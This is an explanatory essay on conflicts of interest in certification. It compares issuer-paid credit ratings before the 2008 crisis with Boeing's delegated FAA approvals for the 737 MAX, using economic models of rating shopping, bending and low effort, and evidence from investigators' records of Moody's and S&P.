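# Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings, Boeing's Delegated Aircraft Approvals and the Lessons for AI Audits

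## How issuer-paid ratings and delegated aircraft approval work

Credit rating agencies grade bonds and other debts by how likely the borrower is to repay, and the sellers of those debts pay for most of the grades. Boeing employs engineers and inspectors who approve its designs and aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. The agencies and these employees are all certifiers, meaning that their approval opens the way for a product's sale or use. In both systems the examined party paid the examiner, and both passed products that failed badly, mortgage securities in 2007 and 2008 and the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. AI developers now fund or host outside evaluations of their own models, which raises the same worry about who pays for AI audits.

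### What a rating is and who relied on it

John Moody published the first securities ratings in 1909, in a book about American railroad bonds. By 2000 mergers had left three large agencies: Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch. Each assigns letter grades, the highest being AAA (Aaa at Moody's). Grades of BBB− or higher are called "investment grade", and lower grades are called "speculative grade", or junk.

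The letters stand for fairly exact quantities. S&P and Fitch grade a bond by its probability of default. Moody's grades by expected loss, which is the probability of default multiplied by the share of the investment that a default would wipe out. According to *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010), a staff report for Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, a bond rated Aaa had to have an expected loss below 0.0016% over five years, or $16 on a $1 million bond. For a bond rated Baa1, two steps above the lowest investment grade, the limit was $6,050. Investors and regulators mostly treated the three agencies' scales as equivalent despite the difference in method.

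Regulators had relied on ratings for decades. From 1931, the federal supervisor of national banks let them carry publicly traded bonds at full book value only if the bonds were rated BBB or better. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, tied the capital that brokers must hold to the ratings of their bonds. The SEC foresaw that brokers would want high ratings and that some agencies might give them to please brokers, so it counted only the ratings of "nationally recognized" agencies, at first the big three. A 2001 rule required banks to hold five times as much capital against a mortgage security rated BBB as against one rated AAA or AA, and ten times as much against one rated BB. A high rating was therefore worth money to a bank whether or not it was accurate.

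Investors such as pension funds and university endowments also relied on ratings because they could not afford to analyse every security they bought. For mortgage securities they could not have done so anyway, because issuers did not generally give investors data on the individual loans. Some large institutions, including the insurer AIG, ran their own models, but AIG still ran into trouble when downgrades triggered contract clauses requiring it to hand over collateral.

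The agencies faced little legal risk from inaccurate ratings. A securities rule exempted them from liability for misstatements in registration documents, and courts accepted that ratings were merely "opinions". In 2006, Congress passed its first law on overseeing the agencies, which barred the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them.

### The move from investor-pays to issuer-pays

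For most of their history, the agencies sold ratings by subscription to the investors who used them, an arrangement known as investor-pays. During the 1970s they switched to issuer-pays, under which the seller of a security chooses an agency and pays it for the rating. S&P switched for corporate bonds in 1974, and its ratings rose afterward.

Lynch (2009), in the law review article *Deeply and Persistently Conflicted*, traces the switch from subscriptions to issuer fees to several simultaneous pressures. In 1970 the railroad company Penn Central defaulted on $82 million of debt, and investors began to insist that new issues carry at least one rating. Issuers now needed ratings, and the agencies realised they could charge them. Copying had also become cheap, so people could get ratings without paying for a subscription. Finally, businesses had grown more complicated, which raised the cost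 of rating them above what subscriptions could cover.

Agencies had reasons to start charging issuers even if nobody wanted lenient ratings. They were losing subscribers because investors could photocopy the ratings, and issuers needed ratings and had the money to pay for them. But the change meant that issuers, rather than investors, chose the agency. Lynch estimates that by the time of the crisis, issuers supplied about 80 to 90% of American agencies' revenue. Moody's and S&P each held about 40% of the market. A few small agencies continued to charge subscribers. The large agencies also issued some "unsolicited" ratings at their own expense, using only public information, and sold issuers advice on how to structure a security before rating it.

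### How a pool of mortgages received an AAA rating

Most of the failed ratings were for structured products, which their makers design with the rating in mind. An arranger, usually an investment bank, pools thousands of home loans in a separate legal entity, which sells bonds backed by the borrowers' payments. The bonds are divided into tranches that absorb losses from defaults in a set order, starting with the lowest tranche and ending with the most senior. In the typical mortgage security described by the commission's staff, 80% of the bonds by value were rated AAA, even though the underlying loans were often subprime, meaning they were made to borrowers with weak credit.

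An example in the same staff report shows how an arranger can make safe bonds out of risky ones. Two $1 bonds each have a one-half chance of defaulting, and the arranger issues two $1 tranches against them. The senior tranche fails only if both bonds default, and the junior tranche fails if either does. If the defaults are independent, the senior tranche fails with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which makes it much safer than either bond, while the junior tranche is riskier, at 0.75. If the two bonds always default together, the senior tranche fails half the time and is no safer than either bond. Its safety therefore depends on the correlation between defaults, and a national fall in house prices makes mortgages default together.

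A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) is a security built from other debts, and many CDOs of the period pooled the BBB tranches of mortgage securities. The arranger then divided this new pool into tranches as well, so an error about correlation entered the calculation twice. About three-quarters of a typical deal was rated AAA.

To get a deal rated, the arranger sent one or more agencies data on the loans and a proposed set of tranches, and asked for a preliminary view. An analyst then ran the pool of loans through a model. From about 1996 to the end of 2006, Moody's model for subprime pools began with an average expected loss, calculated from loan traits such as the size of each loan relative to the value of the house (the loan-to-value ratio), the borrower's credit score and the paperwork on income. Raising the average loan-to-value ratio by ten percentage points lifted the expected loss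 of one example pool from 2.96% to 4.76%. The analyst adjusted the expected loss based on Moody's opinion of the lender, then turned it into a curve showing the probability of each possible size of loss.

The next step was to work out how much of that loss would reach each tranche. Call the loss on the whole pool L, and call the amount that the lower tranches can absorb the credit support, CS. In the commission staff's simplified account, the expected loss on the tranche is

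Σ p(L) × (L − CS), summed over every L greater than CS,

where p(L) is the probability of a loss of that size. If the pool loses $3 million and the credit support is $1 million, $2 million gets through. The analyst translated the result into an effect on the bond's yield, compared it with a fixed schedule, and read off a grade.

SEC Actions' *SEC Staff Report On Credit Rating Agencies*, which describes the regulator's examination of the three firms, reports that arrangers designed the deals, could alter them to get the rating they wanted, for instance by enlarging the lower tranches, and had substantial influence over which agencies got the work. Altering a deal until it passes is legitimate if the rating standard stays the same, because larger lower tranches do make the senior bonds safer.

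A committee of analysts and managers decided the rating. The lead analyst presented the deal, and the members discussed it and voted. They could adjust the model's result, so the published rating could differ from it. The agency normally earned its full fee only if the arranger used the rating. The SEC told the House of Representatives that each of the three agencies had policies restricting analysts from taking part in fee discussions, so on paper the person running the model was separate from the person selling the service.

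This process required many judgements, including how good a lender was, how far defaults would move together, and what house prices would do. In 2003 Moody's introduced a newer model, at first for higher-quality mortgages, that ran each loan through 1,250 economic scenarios in which house prices rose by about 4% a year on average. An analyst could have sincerely believed that assumption in 2003, as many people outside the agencies did. An agency could also have kept such an assumption because it was good for business, and the finished rating would look the same in either case.

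### How far the ratings fell

Between 2000 and 2007, Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities and $736 billion of CDOs. By value, it gave its top grade to 90% of the mortgage securities and 84% of the CDOs. The three agencies' combined annual revenue rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, and most of the increase came from complex products, according to Senator Carl Levin's opening statement at a 2010 hearing, published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee.

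Then house prices fell by 31% nationally between their peak and early 2009. Moody's downgraded about 80% of the Aaa mortgage tranches issued in 2006, and just under 10% of these tranches had failed to make a promised payment of principal by the time the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission staff wrote in mid-2010. Moody's downgraded more than 90% of the 2006 Aaa CDO notes, and 80% failed to pay in full. Both records were disastrous against an intended expected loss of $16 per $1 million, but most Aaa mortgage tranches were still paying, unlike most Aaa CDO notes, which matters for any argument about fault.

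*The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) reports that Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches across all structured products in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of which had been rated AAA. Structured securities that Moody's downgraded in 2008 fell by an average of 5.6 rating steps, whereas corporate bonds whose ratings changed in the 2000 to 2002 recession moved down by an average of 1.8.

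### What the FAA certifies, and why it delegates

An airliner needs three approvals before an airline can fly it. A type certificate covers the design, which must meet the safety regulations. A production certificate covers the manufacturer's factories and quality system, which must be able to build copies of that design. An airworthiness certificate covers a single aeroplane, identified by serial number, which must match the design and be safe to operate.

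The type certificate takes longest, typically five to eight years. The manufacturer briefs the FAA on the proposed design, and the FAA decides which regulations apply. The manufacturer then submits a plan of tests and analyses. Inspectors check that the test parts match the drawings, and specialists check the results against each rule before the FAA conducts its own flight tests. The law requires the manufacturer to *show* that the design complies and the FAA to *find* that it does. The FAA can delegate the finding to a private person, whom it calls a designee.

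Congress has allowed this delegation since 1958. Its defenders usually argue that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few staff to do the work itself and that industry engineers keep up better with new technology. The Special Committee to review the Federal Aviation Administration's Aircraft Certification Process, a panel of aviation experts that the Secretary of Transportation appointed after the 737 MAX crashes, makes both arguments in its *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020). The committee counted about 7,500 designees against some 1,340 staff in the FAA's certification service. The acting head of the FAA told senators in 2019 that ending delegation would take roughly 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. The committee also argued that engineers who leave industry for government gradually lose touch with new technology, so a system staffed only by the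 FAA would fall behind the designs it examined. Even some critics of Boeing's arrangement accept this point about technology.

The FAA cannot delegate to designees the power to grant exemptions, approve unproven technologies, or write the special conditions that apply when a novel feature falls outside the existing rules. It may also review any finding a designee makes, but it doesn't have to review them all.

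### From FAA appointees to Boeing's own unit

Delegation can take different forms, and Boeing's changed in the 2000s. *Boeing pressured FAA-authorized engineers on safety issues*, a Seattle Times investigation (Gates and Baker, 2019), describes the older form. Before 2004, a Boeing engineer who did safety work for the FAA was a Designated Engineering Representative. Boeing paid the engineer's salary, but the FAA appointed the engineer, who reported directly to technical counterparts at the agency. One veteran of the system, who still works that way for smaller companies, said that he calls his FAA adviser when he needs guidance and that the FAA audits his work each year before renewing his authority.

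Under the newer form, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the FAA authorises a unit inside the company, and the company picks the unit's members. At Boeing, managers appoint these members, who report to them and are called authorized representatives in documents from the 737 MAX period. One version of Boeing's internal manual for the unit told members who felt pressure from managers to raise it first with a higher-level Boeing manager. The same manual said members would be appraised partly on whether they completed their duties "in a timely and cooperative manner", which a manager could read as a request for ordinary professionalism or as a warning to anyone who held up the schedule.

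The FAA and Boeing dispute that the engineers are isolated. The FAA told Gates and Baker that unit members have frequent contact with its staff and can raise concerns directly, but former members said they rarely dealt with the FAA. Boeing pointed to the training that the FAA requires. Boeing's managers must also take a course on undue pressure, the FAA's term for interference by company staff with a unit member's certification work. A team of FAA specialists supervises each ODA, reviews it every year and audits it in detail every two years, but the FAA no longer chooses the individual members or works with them daily.

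### Who holds power over the certifier

The table compares issuer-paid ratings with both versions of the Boeing system. It covers the rating agency and its analysts separately because the issuer hires the agency but has no direct say over an analyst's career.

| | Rating agency under issuer-pays | Boeing designee before 2004 | Boeing ODA unit member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The issuer or arranger, deal by deal | Boeing, by salary | Boeing, by salary |
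| Who selects | The issuer or arranger | The FAA | Boeing managers |
| Who appraises and promotes | Agency managers, for the analyst | The FAA for the certification work; Boeing for the rest of the career | Boeing managers |
| Who can dismiss | Agency managers can dismiss the analyst; the issuer can take its next deal elsewhere | The FAA could end the designation; Boeing could end the job | Boeing can end both; the FAA can withdraw the unit's authority |
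| Whom the verdict is meant to serve | Investors, with little legal liability to them | The FAA, by legal duty | The FAA, by legal duty |

Payment alone does not separate the second column from the third, since Boeing paid the salary throughout. The difference lies in selection, appraisal and dismissal. Anyone who blames the 737 MAX on the fact that Boeing paid its own examiners has to reckon with the older designees, whom it also paid and whom several of the engineers in the Seattle Times investigation remember as independent. (They are remembering a system they preferred, after two crashes, so their testimony needs some discount.)

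The main difference between credit ratings and aircraft approvals is the market. A rating agency sells ratings to many clients and competes for them with two close rivals. In 2000 each of the three rated between 50% and 70% of new mortgage securities, most of which carried more than one rating. By 2007 Moody's and S&P were each rating over 90%, and Fitch had dropped to around 40%. An agency can therefore lose business quickly, but it can survive losing any one client, and it has a public reputation that investors can eventually check against defaults. A unit member sells nothing, has no rivals and works for a single employer. Refusing an approval disrupts that employer's schedule and may harm the member's own career. But the member also has a legal duty that has no counterpart at a rating agency. While making findings, the member represents the head of the FAA, and to keep the role must act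 independently and "with the highest degree of objectivity", in the words of the Special Committee.

### The 737 MAX, and both systems in 2026

The FAA certified the 737 MAX 8 in 2017, after a five-year project in which Boeing's ODA unit made many of the findings. One of the aircraft crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people, and regulators around the world grounded the aircraft. Investigators implicated a piece of flight-control software in both accidents.

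Boeing kept its ODA, but the FAA took back the power to issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. Those certificates cover finished aeroplanes. The MAX's fault was in its design, which had passed type certification earlier, so the most visible penalty did not affect the kind of delegation under which the failure had occurred.

To press for improvements, the FAA renewed the whole authorization in May 2022 for three years instead of the usual five, according to a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025). In May 2025 it granted another three years from 1 June (FAA, 2025). Aviación al Día's *FAA extends program allowing Boeing to perform certain tasks* (2025) reports that the agency said it had seen improvements "in most areas", and cites a 2024 report that more than 1,000 Boeing employees were doing work on the FAA's behalf. In July 2026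 the FAA returned the last airworthiness certificates to Boeing, based on eight months of production data (FAA, 2026), so the unit has regained what it had lost. In October the FAA cleared the 737 MAX 10, the largest version of the aircraft, after extensive safety reviews and thousands of hours of test flights, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026).

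The issuer-pays model survived the 2008 financial crisis in much the same way. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American reform after the crisis, required federal regulators to remove ratings from their rules and created an SEC office to examine the rating agencies each year. In 2026, issuers still choose among the large agencies and pay for most of those agencies' ratings.

Whether that is reckless depends on why the verdicts were wrong. They may have been honest errors, which the certifier's evidence and methods would have produced whoever paid. House prices, for example, had not fallen nationally since the Great Depression, and engineers misjudge new systems in every industry. The payer may also have selected for favourable verdicts. An issuer can ask several agencies for a rating and publish only the most favourable, a practice known as rating shopping, which makes published ratings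 too high even if every agency is honest. Similarly, a company that appoints its own certifiers could choose agreeable people. Finally, the certifier may have bent its verdict, making it more favourable than its own evidence or standards support because of who pays, perhaps without being aware of it. Better models would reduce honest error but do little about bending. Taking the choice of certifier away from the payer would stop rating shopping, but it would not fix a bad model. The remedy therefore depends on which of these happened at the rating agencies and which at Boeing.

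## What theory predicts when the examined party pays the examiner

A paid certifier can be wrong through honest error, selection by the payer or bending. It may also miss problems because it doesn't look very hard, since nobody who pays it wants it to. Economists have modelled all four mechanisms for rating agencies, and simple numerical examples are enough to show how the models work. Each mechanism would leave somewhat different evidence.

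### Honest errors that the product magnifies

Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, use a two-bond pool like the one in the commission staff's example, but give each bond a 10% chance of default. The senior tranche's risk is then 1% if the defaults are independent, and 10% if they always coincide. Between those extremes,

P(both default) = p² + c × p(1 − p),

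where p is each bond's default probability and c is the correlation between defaults. A correlation of 0.2 gives 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.09 = 2.8%. An analyst who assumed independence would therefore understate the senior tranche's risk by almost two-thirds, while being exactly right about each bond.

More bonds allow more safe tranches. With three independent bonds, the tranches fail 0.1%, 2.8% and 27.1% of the time, so two-thirds of the pool is safer than the bonds in it. The arranger can also combine junior tranches from separate pools and divide them again. The junior tranche of a two-bond pool fails 19% of the time, but a senior tranche made from two of them fails only 3.6% of the time if all four bonds are independent, or 10% if they always default together.

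Coval and colleagues then simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds, in which each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting over five years. The middle tranche of each pool, which absorbed losses between 6% and 12%, earned the lowest investment grade, BBB−. The middle tranche of a CDO built from those 40 tranches earned AAA. When they raised the bonds' default probability from 5% to 7.5%, the AAA tranche fell to BBB−, although the bonds would have moved only within the BB grades. At 10%, it lost half its expected payoff, while the senior tranche of an original pool lost about 0.01%.

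This fits the record of the crisis, in which most Aaa mortgage tranches were still paying in 2010 and most Aaa CDO notes were not. A small error in the assumptions about mortgages would have produced that pattern, whether the error was honest or deliberate.

Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches, but that number alone is weak evidence of bad faith. Thousands of deals relied on similar assumptions about house prices and correlation, and an error in a shared assumption pushes every rating the same way. Honest mistakes could therefore have made many ratings too lenient at once, instead of making some too lenient and others too harsh.

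Coval and colleagues think the agencies, regulators and investors all failed to appreciate how fragile the agencies' estimates were. Large-scale subprime lending was new, so there was little default history to learn from. They also recount a call in March 2007 in which Fitch told an investment firm that its model assumed steadily rising house prices and would break down completely if prices fell by 1% or 2% for an extended period. Fitch's openness with investors suggests it wasn't hiding the weakness. Coval and colleagues propose treating default rates and correlations as uncertain, which would have meant far fewer AAA ratings. An agency that did this alone would presumably have lost business, so the fee may help explain why an honest error lasted.

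### Selection among honest opinions

Skreta and Veldkamp, in research from 2009, suppose that every agency gives an unbiased forecast and that the issuer can shop among them. The size of the resulting bias is easy to calculate if the agencies' errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. For two errors X and Y,

max(X, Y) = (X + Y)/2 + |X − Y|/2.

The first term averages zero. The difference X − Y has a standard deviation of √2 σ, so its absolute value averages 2σ/√π, and half of that is σ/√π, or 0.56σ. The more favourable of two honest opinions is therefore too favourable by 0.56 standard deviations on average. The most favourable of three is too favourable by 3σ/(2√π), or 0.85σ.

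The bias grows with σ. The best of three opinions overrates a bond by about a fifth of a rating step if σ is a quarter of a step, and by 1.7 steps if σ is two steps. Issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s, yet upgrades were more common than downgrades until shortly before the crisis. Skreta and Veldkamp explain the timing by arguing that assets became more complex, which gave honest agencies more to disagree about and so raised σ.

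Shopping has a smaller effect when agencies' errors are correlated. If the errors of two agencies have a correlation of 0.8, the more favourable opinion is on average only 0.25σ too favourable, because the two opinions differ less. The more of the failure a shared assumption about house prices explains, the less of it shopping can explain.

Investors who know that an issuer asked three agencies and published one rating can also discount it. Shopping misleads them only if they trust the rating or don't know how many agencies the issuer asked. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009) quotes Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's, admitting that there was a lot of shopping and that the market did not know which agencies had seen a deal without being hired.

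An arranger can exploit even a single honest agency with a fixed standard by altering a deal until it passes. Every rating model overrates some pools and underrates others, so an arranger who can run many versions of a deal through the model will tend to find the ones it overrates. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro's 2010 revision of *The Credit Ratings Game* treats this kind of restructuring as another form of rating shopping.

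### Bending, and when reputation prevents it

The agencies' standard defence is that yielding to issuers would ruin their own business. S&P told the SEC in 2002 that the value of its ratings business depended wholly on the market's confidence in it. In the model by Bolton and colleagues, this defence holds only under certain conditions.

In their model an investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and a bad one defaults with probability p. The agency receives a private signal that is correct with probability e. The issuer pays the fee only if it publishes the rating, and no issuer will pay to publish a bad one. If the investment defaults, investors discover whether the agency had seen a bad signal, and if it had, they ignore its ratings from then on. Call the discounted value of the agency's future profits R. An agency with a bad signal can report it honestly, earn no fee and keep R.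 Or it can inflate the rating, collect the fee and lose R with probability e × p. It inflates if

fee > e × p × R.

Put generally, a certifier bends if the gain now exceeds the chance of exposure times the discounted value of its reputation.

For a single ordinary bond, the defence holds up well. Jeon and Lovo (2013), in *Credit Rating Industry*, put the typical fee for rating a $200 million corporate bond at $80,000 to $100,000. If the agency's signal is right 90% of the time and a bad bond has a 20% chance of default, an inflated rating has an 18% chance of being exposed. Inflating the rating for a $100,000 fee is then profitable only if the agency's reputation is worth less than about $556,000. By comparison, Moody's made a net profit of $701 million in 2007 alone.

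An agency has more reason to bend for a large client, because refusing puts all of that client's future deals at risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that an arranger's future business is worth $120 million to the agency and the agency's reputation is worth $5 billion. If the chance of exposure is 18%, bending has an expected cost of $900 million, and the agency refuses. If the chance is 2%, the expected cost is $100 million, and the agency bends. Exposure could come from any of the deals the agency would inflate for that client, so the chance would often be higher than for one bond. Still, the threat to leave was credible. In one SEC sample, 12 arrangers accounted for 80% of the subprime mortgage deals. Loosening the agency's own standard to keep such a client is called catering, which is a form of bending.

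During a boom, every term of the condition changes in a way that makes honest ratings less likely. Fewer bad investments default, so exposure is less likely. More investors take ratings at face value, so issuers will pay more for a high one, and the volume of deals grows. Near the end of a boom, the agency also has less future business to protect. The 2010 version of the model illustrates this with two periods. In the second, the agency has no reputation left to protect and always inflates ratings. It stays honest in the first only if the later profits exceed the present gain by a factor of 1/(e × p). That factor is 5.6 if the chance of exposure is 18%, and 50 if it is 2%. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, likewise argue that the value of reputation rises and falls with fees, default rates and expectations about the future.

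*Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) finds that reputation disciplines an agency only if a large enough share of its income comes from something other than complex products. Otherwise the agency is sometimes lax, and once its reputation is good enough it always inflates its ratings, because investors already trust it. Moody's earned 44% of its revenue from structured products in 2006, against 32% from corporate bonds, according to Coval and colleagues. As evidence, Mathis and colleagues point out that the share of subprime securities rated AAA rose over the preceding eight years, other things equal. This is only weak support, because an honest agency that had grown too optimistic about house prices would also have rated a rising share AAA.

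Reputation may also have mattered less to the agencies than they claimed. Jeon and Lovo observe that the large agencies stayed powerful after the crisis had destroyed their credibility. This fits the "regulatory license" view, which holds that issuers pay for a high rating because it lowers investors' regulatory costs, whether or not anyone believes it. If so, an agency loses little business when its reputation suffers.

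The weakest assumption in the model is that investors can tell, after a default, whether the agency lied. Bolton and colleagues call it "somewhat extreme", and the continuing arguments about the ratings of 2007 are evidence against it. When outsiders cannot tell a dishonest rating from an honest one that turned out wrong, an agency that lies is less likely to be punished, and an honest agency may be punished anyway.

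### Low effort without falsehood

An agency can avoid choosing between honesty and the fee by not looking for bad news. In the model above, investors punish an agency for hiding a bad signal it saw, which an agency that never looked can't have done.

Suppose a rating agency earns a $100,000 fee per deal, checking a sample of loan files costs $20,000, and the check would stop one deal in ten. Checking then costs the agency an average of $30,000 per deal in expenses and lost fees, while most of the benefit goes to investors. No rule required the agencies to verify the loans. When one agency reviewed 45 files, it found the appearance of fraud or misrepresentation in almost every one, according to an SEC finding that Bolton and colleagues cite.

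An error caused by low effort is neither bending nor honest error. It is not bending, because the verdict matches the certifier's evidence. It is not honest error, because it depends on who paid, since a different payer might have bought better evidence.

Regulation can make the problem worse. *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2010) finds that issuer-paid agencies generally publish informative ratings, but can stop gathering information entirely if regulators reward high ratings strongly enough. Regulators gave this kind of reward when they let banks hold less capital against AAA securities.

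If issuers pay a rating agency in advance, whatever the rating turns out to be, the agency gains nothing by inflating it, but it also gains nothing by working hard once it has the money. Bolton and colleagues conclude that upfront fees need to come with outside oversight of the agency's methods. In their analysis, an agency that is paid upfront and whose effort nobody can verify does the minimum, its assessment is no better than a coin toss, and issuers who foresee this stop hiring it.

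### What goes wrong when investors pay

Making the users of ratings pay removes the issuer's hold over the agency, but users can then copy ratings from subscribers instead of paying, a problem that helped end the subscription model. Suppose a rating costs $100,000 to produce and is worth $5,000 to each of 100 investors. It is worth $500,000 in total, so somebody should produce it. If 12 investors subscribe and the other 88 copy from them, the agency collects $60,000, so it either skips the rating or does $60,000 worth of work.

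Cole and Cooley's *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* compares investor-pays and issuer-pays ratings. Having investors pay is efficient if the agency can overcome free riding among investors; otherwise the agency produces too little information. Having issuers pay is efficient if they must disclose the ratings they buy. If they can choose which ratings to disclose, the published information is distorted and issuers over-invest in ratings, presumably because they pay for some they never publish.

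Cole and Cooley are also more hopeful about reputation than Mathis and colleagues are. In Cole and Cooley's model, reputation keeps ratings sound, and they blame the distortions more on regulators' reliance on ratings than on who pays. They have a point, because a bank that could hold less capital against an AAA security also wanted the AAA, so charging the bank instead of the issuer would not have given the agency a stricter client. But a capital rule that makes high ratings valuable also makes issuers willing to pay more for them, so the two explanations are compatible.

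### The salaried certifier

A Boeing unit member collects no fee, but the same condition for bending a finding applies. The member may earn a good appraisal or a promotion, or keep the job, but could lose their career and professional standing if someone traces a bad finding back to them.

Suppose that holding up an approval would cost the member $5,000 in future pay. Suppose also a one in 100,000 chance that the finding is wrong, contributes to an accident and is traced to the member, who would then lose $3 million. By the formula, the expected loss from signing is $30, far less than $5,000, so a purely selfish member would sign almost anything. Airliners rarely crash, which suggests that the formula leaves out a good deal, including conscience, legal duty, colleagues who check the work, and the FAA's power to review any finding before the aircraft flies. Still, the formula shows why fear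 of a distant accident is a poor safeguard by itself.

Selection works here through hiring. If managers appoint the most accommodating of three equally competent candidates, the appointee will on average be 0.85 standard deviations more accommodating than the average candidate, even if nobody ever pressures them. Low effort might mean setting a deadline too short for a thorough review. Honest error can spread, as it did with CDOs, when several safety analyses share a mistaken assumption and engineers treat them as independent.

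An arranger that has sold its bonds has passed much of the risk to investors. Boeing, by contrast, has strong reasons as a company to want accurate findings, because it remains answerable for its aircraft and loses orders if they crash. A manager whose own appraisal depends on this year's schedule may have weaker ones, so at Boeing one would look for pressure from particular managers over particular deadlines.

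### Tests that could tell the explanations apart

Four questions help to separate these mechanisms, though none settles the matter alone.

- Do the errors lean one way? Bending and selection both produce verdicts that are too favourable. So does low effort, if approval is what happens when nobody finds a problem. Honest errors should balance out over many unrelated products and periods, but one shared assumption can tilt a whole generation of ratings.
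- Do the errors grow with the fee, or with the client's importance? Bending predicts that they do. Selection predicts that they grow with the number of certifiers the client could have asked and with how much those certifiers disagree, which gives statisticians a way to separate shopping from catering. Honest error predicts no link to fees, unless large clients also happen to bring the most complex products.
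- Do the verdicts depart from the certifier's own model or notes? This comes closest to the definition of bending, provided the departures are mostly favourable and the certifier has no good reason for them. A lazy certifier's verdict will agree with its file, and the file will be thin. The test misses an agency that loosens the model itself, because every later rating will then match the model perfectly.
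- Do the errors vanish when the payer changes? Errors due to bending should shrink once the examined party stops paying, and errors due to selection once it stops choosing. Honest errors should stay. The comparison is fair only if the products are alike and the new payer funds as much work as the old one did, since an agency that loses its revenue to free riders may swap flattering errors for careless ones.

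## What internal records showed about the rating agencies

Checking whether a rating departed from the agency's own model or notes requires reading the agency's files. American investigators did so in four inquiries between 2007 and 2017. They found strong evidence that Moody's and S&P considered the risk of losing business when they set their standards. The evidence on whether this changed particular ratings, and by how much, is weaker.

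### Who obtained the records

The SEC's staff examined Fitch, Moody's and S&P first, and reported in July 2008. They had access to more than two million emails and other internal messages, according to the Risk.net article *A cattle market?*. None of the three agencies had comprehensive written procedures for rating mortgage securities and CDOs, and they had not always documented significant parts of the rating process, according to the findings quoted in Corporate Law and Governance's *USA credit rating agencies SEC report* (2008). Bent ratings are harder to detect when there is no written standard to compare them with.

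In the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report, published in January 2011, the majority of members called the rating agencies "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction". The majority blamed flawed models, pressure from the firms that paid for ratings, the drive for market share, and a shortage of resources despite record profits.

*Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), published three months later by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, quotes far more internal messages. The subcommittee's staff spent two years on it but looked only at Moody's and S&P, as Insurance Journal (2011) noted, so Fitch's conduct is much less well documented.

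The Justice Department and a group of states then settled with S&P in 2015 for $1.375 billion and with Moody's in 2017 for almost $864 million. Each company agreed to a statement of facts. These statements are the most reliable of the documents because each company's lawyers had strong reason to contest damaging sentences.

### The mortgage model that S&P did not finish

Frank Raiter ran S&P's residential mortgage ratings until 2005. In *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter* (2010), he told senators that S&P built its 1996 model on about 250,000 loans and its next one, introduced in late 2002 or early 2003, on about 650,000. His staff had meanwhile collected data on 2.8 million loans. By early 2004, their preliminary analysis suggested that the model in use understated the risk of some subprime and "Alt-A" loans (a category between prime and subprime). S&P adjusted the model in March 2005,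 but to Raiter's knowledge it never introduced a version based on the full data. For three budgets in a row, managers refused his requests for money to develop one and gave no reasons.

So S&P's analysts knew of a problem for about a year while the agency kept rating with the old model. Raiter explained that his group already had around 92% of the market or more, and a better model would not have added revenue, which would make this a case of low effort. *Rating agencies "sold their souls"* reports that he also recalled a real disagreement: the manager who monitored existing mortgage ratings did not believe S&P needed data on individual loans. The article also notes that Raiter had not mentioned his worries about the modelling budget when he testified to Congress in November 2003.

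S&P told the Senate investigators that it had made "concerted efforts" to use new data, but more data did not necessarily mean a stricter model. An equation fitted to 640,000 loans had predicted fewer defaults on adjustable-rate mortgages than on fixed-rate ones, and S&P left it out of the model because it seemed implausible.

In 2005 Frank Parisi, a director in mortgage research at S&P, wrote in an email that the agency could have released a new version of its model months earlier if it did not have to "massage the sub-prime and Alt-A numbers to preserve market share". The email is harder to explain as an effort to save money. If Parisi was right, S&P was compromising its standard, but the email does not show which numbers changed or what the ratings would otherwise have been.

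Moody's also spent little on its models. It generally bought no new loan data for its mortgage model between 2002 and 2006. Its New York CDO group had seven lawyers for 40 to 60 deals a year in 1999 and about 12 for more than 600 deals in 2006, so the number of deals per lawyer rose from between six and nine to about 50. Gary Witt, a managing director, worked on improving the CDO model at night and at weekends because deals filled his working week. He told the Senate investigators that he had not thought the ratings were wrong, but that Moody's was "not allocating nearly enough resources to get the ratings right".

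### Market share in S&P's CDO criteria

The clearest evidence about motive concerns S&P's CDO model. The head of S&P's CDO group set two goals for a 2004 update, according to the Justice Department's *Annex 1*, a statement of facts that S&P agreed to in 2015. The first was to protect existing business by barely affecting deals backed by speculative-grade debt. The second was to improve results for investment-grade deals by two or three notches (rating steps), to gain market share in synthetic CDOs, which use derivatives to take on the risk of debts without owning them. When a senior analyst proposed changes that would have lost S&P business, the head of the group objected.

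Targets such as a result two notches better were commercial, because a modeller estimating risk cannot know beforehand what the result should be. S&P's published code said that fees must not be a factor in its analysis. The targets' effect is less clear, because S&P never adopted the table of default rates that the head of the group wanted to use.

S&P planned to release the finished model, E3, after 11 July 2005 and showed it to several investment banks. One bank replied that the old version had given S&P the "best" ratings of the three agencies for certain lower-rated pools, an advantage S&P would lose with E3. On 20 July a managing director reported that S&P had "toned down and slowed down" the release. The Senate investigators found that S&P took more than another year to implement E3, partly because managers could not agree whether to re-rate existing CDOs.

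Here the records show every step from a client's complaint to a decision about the standard. S&P may have given an inflated rating to any CDO that it rated on the old version in the meantime and that would have fared worse under E3. The agreed statement does not include the names or number of such deals.

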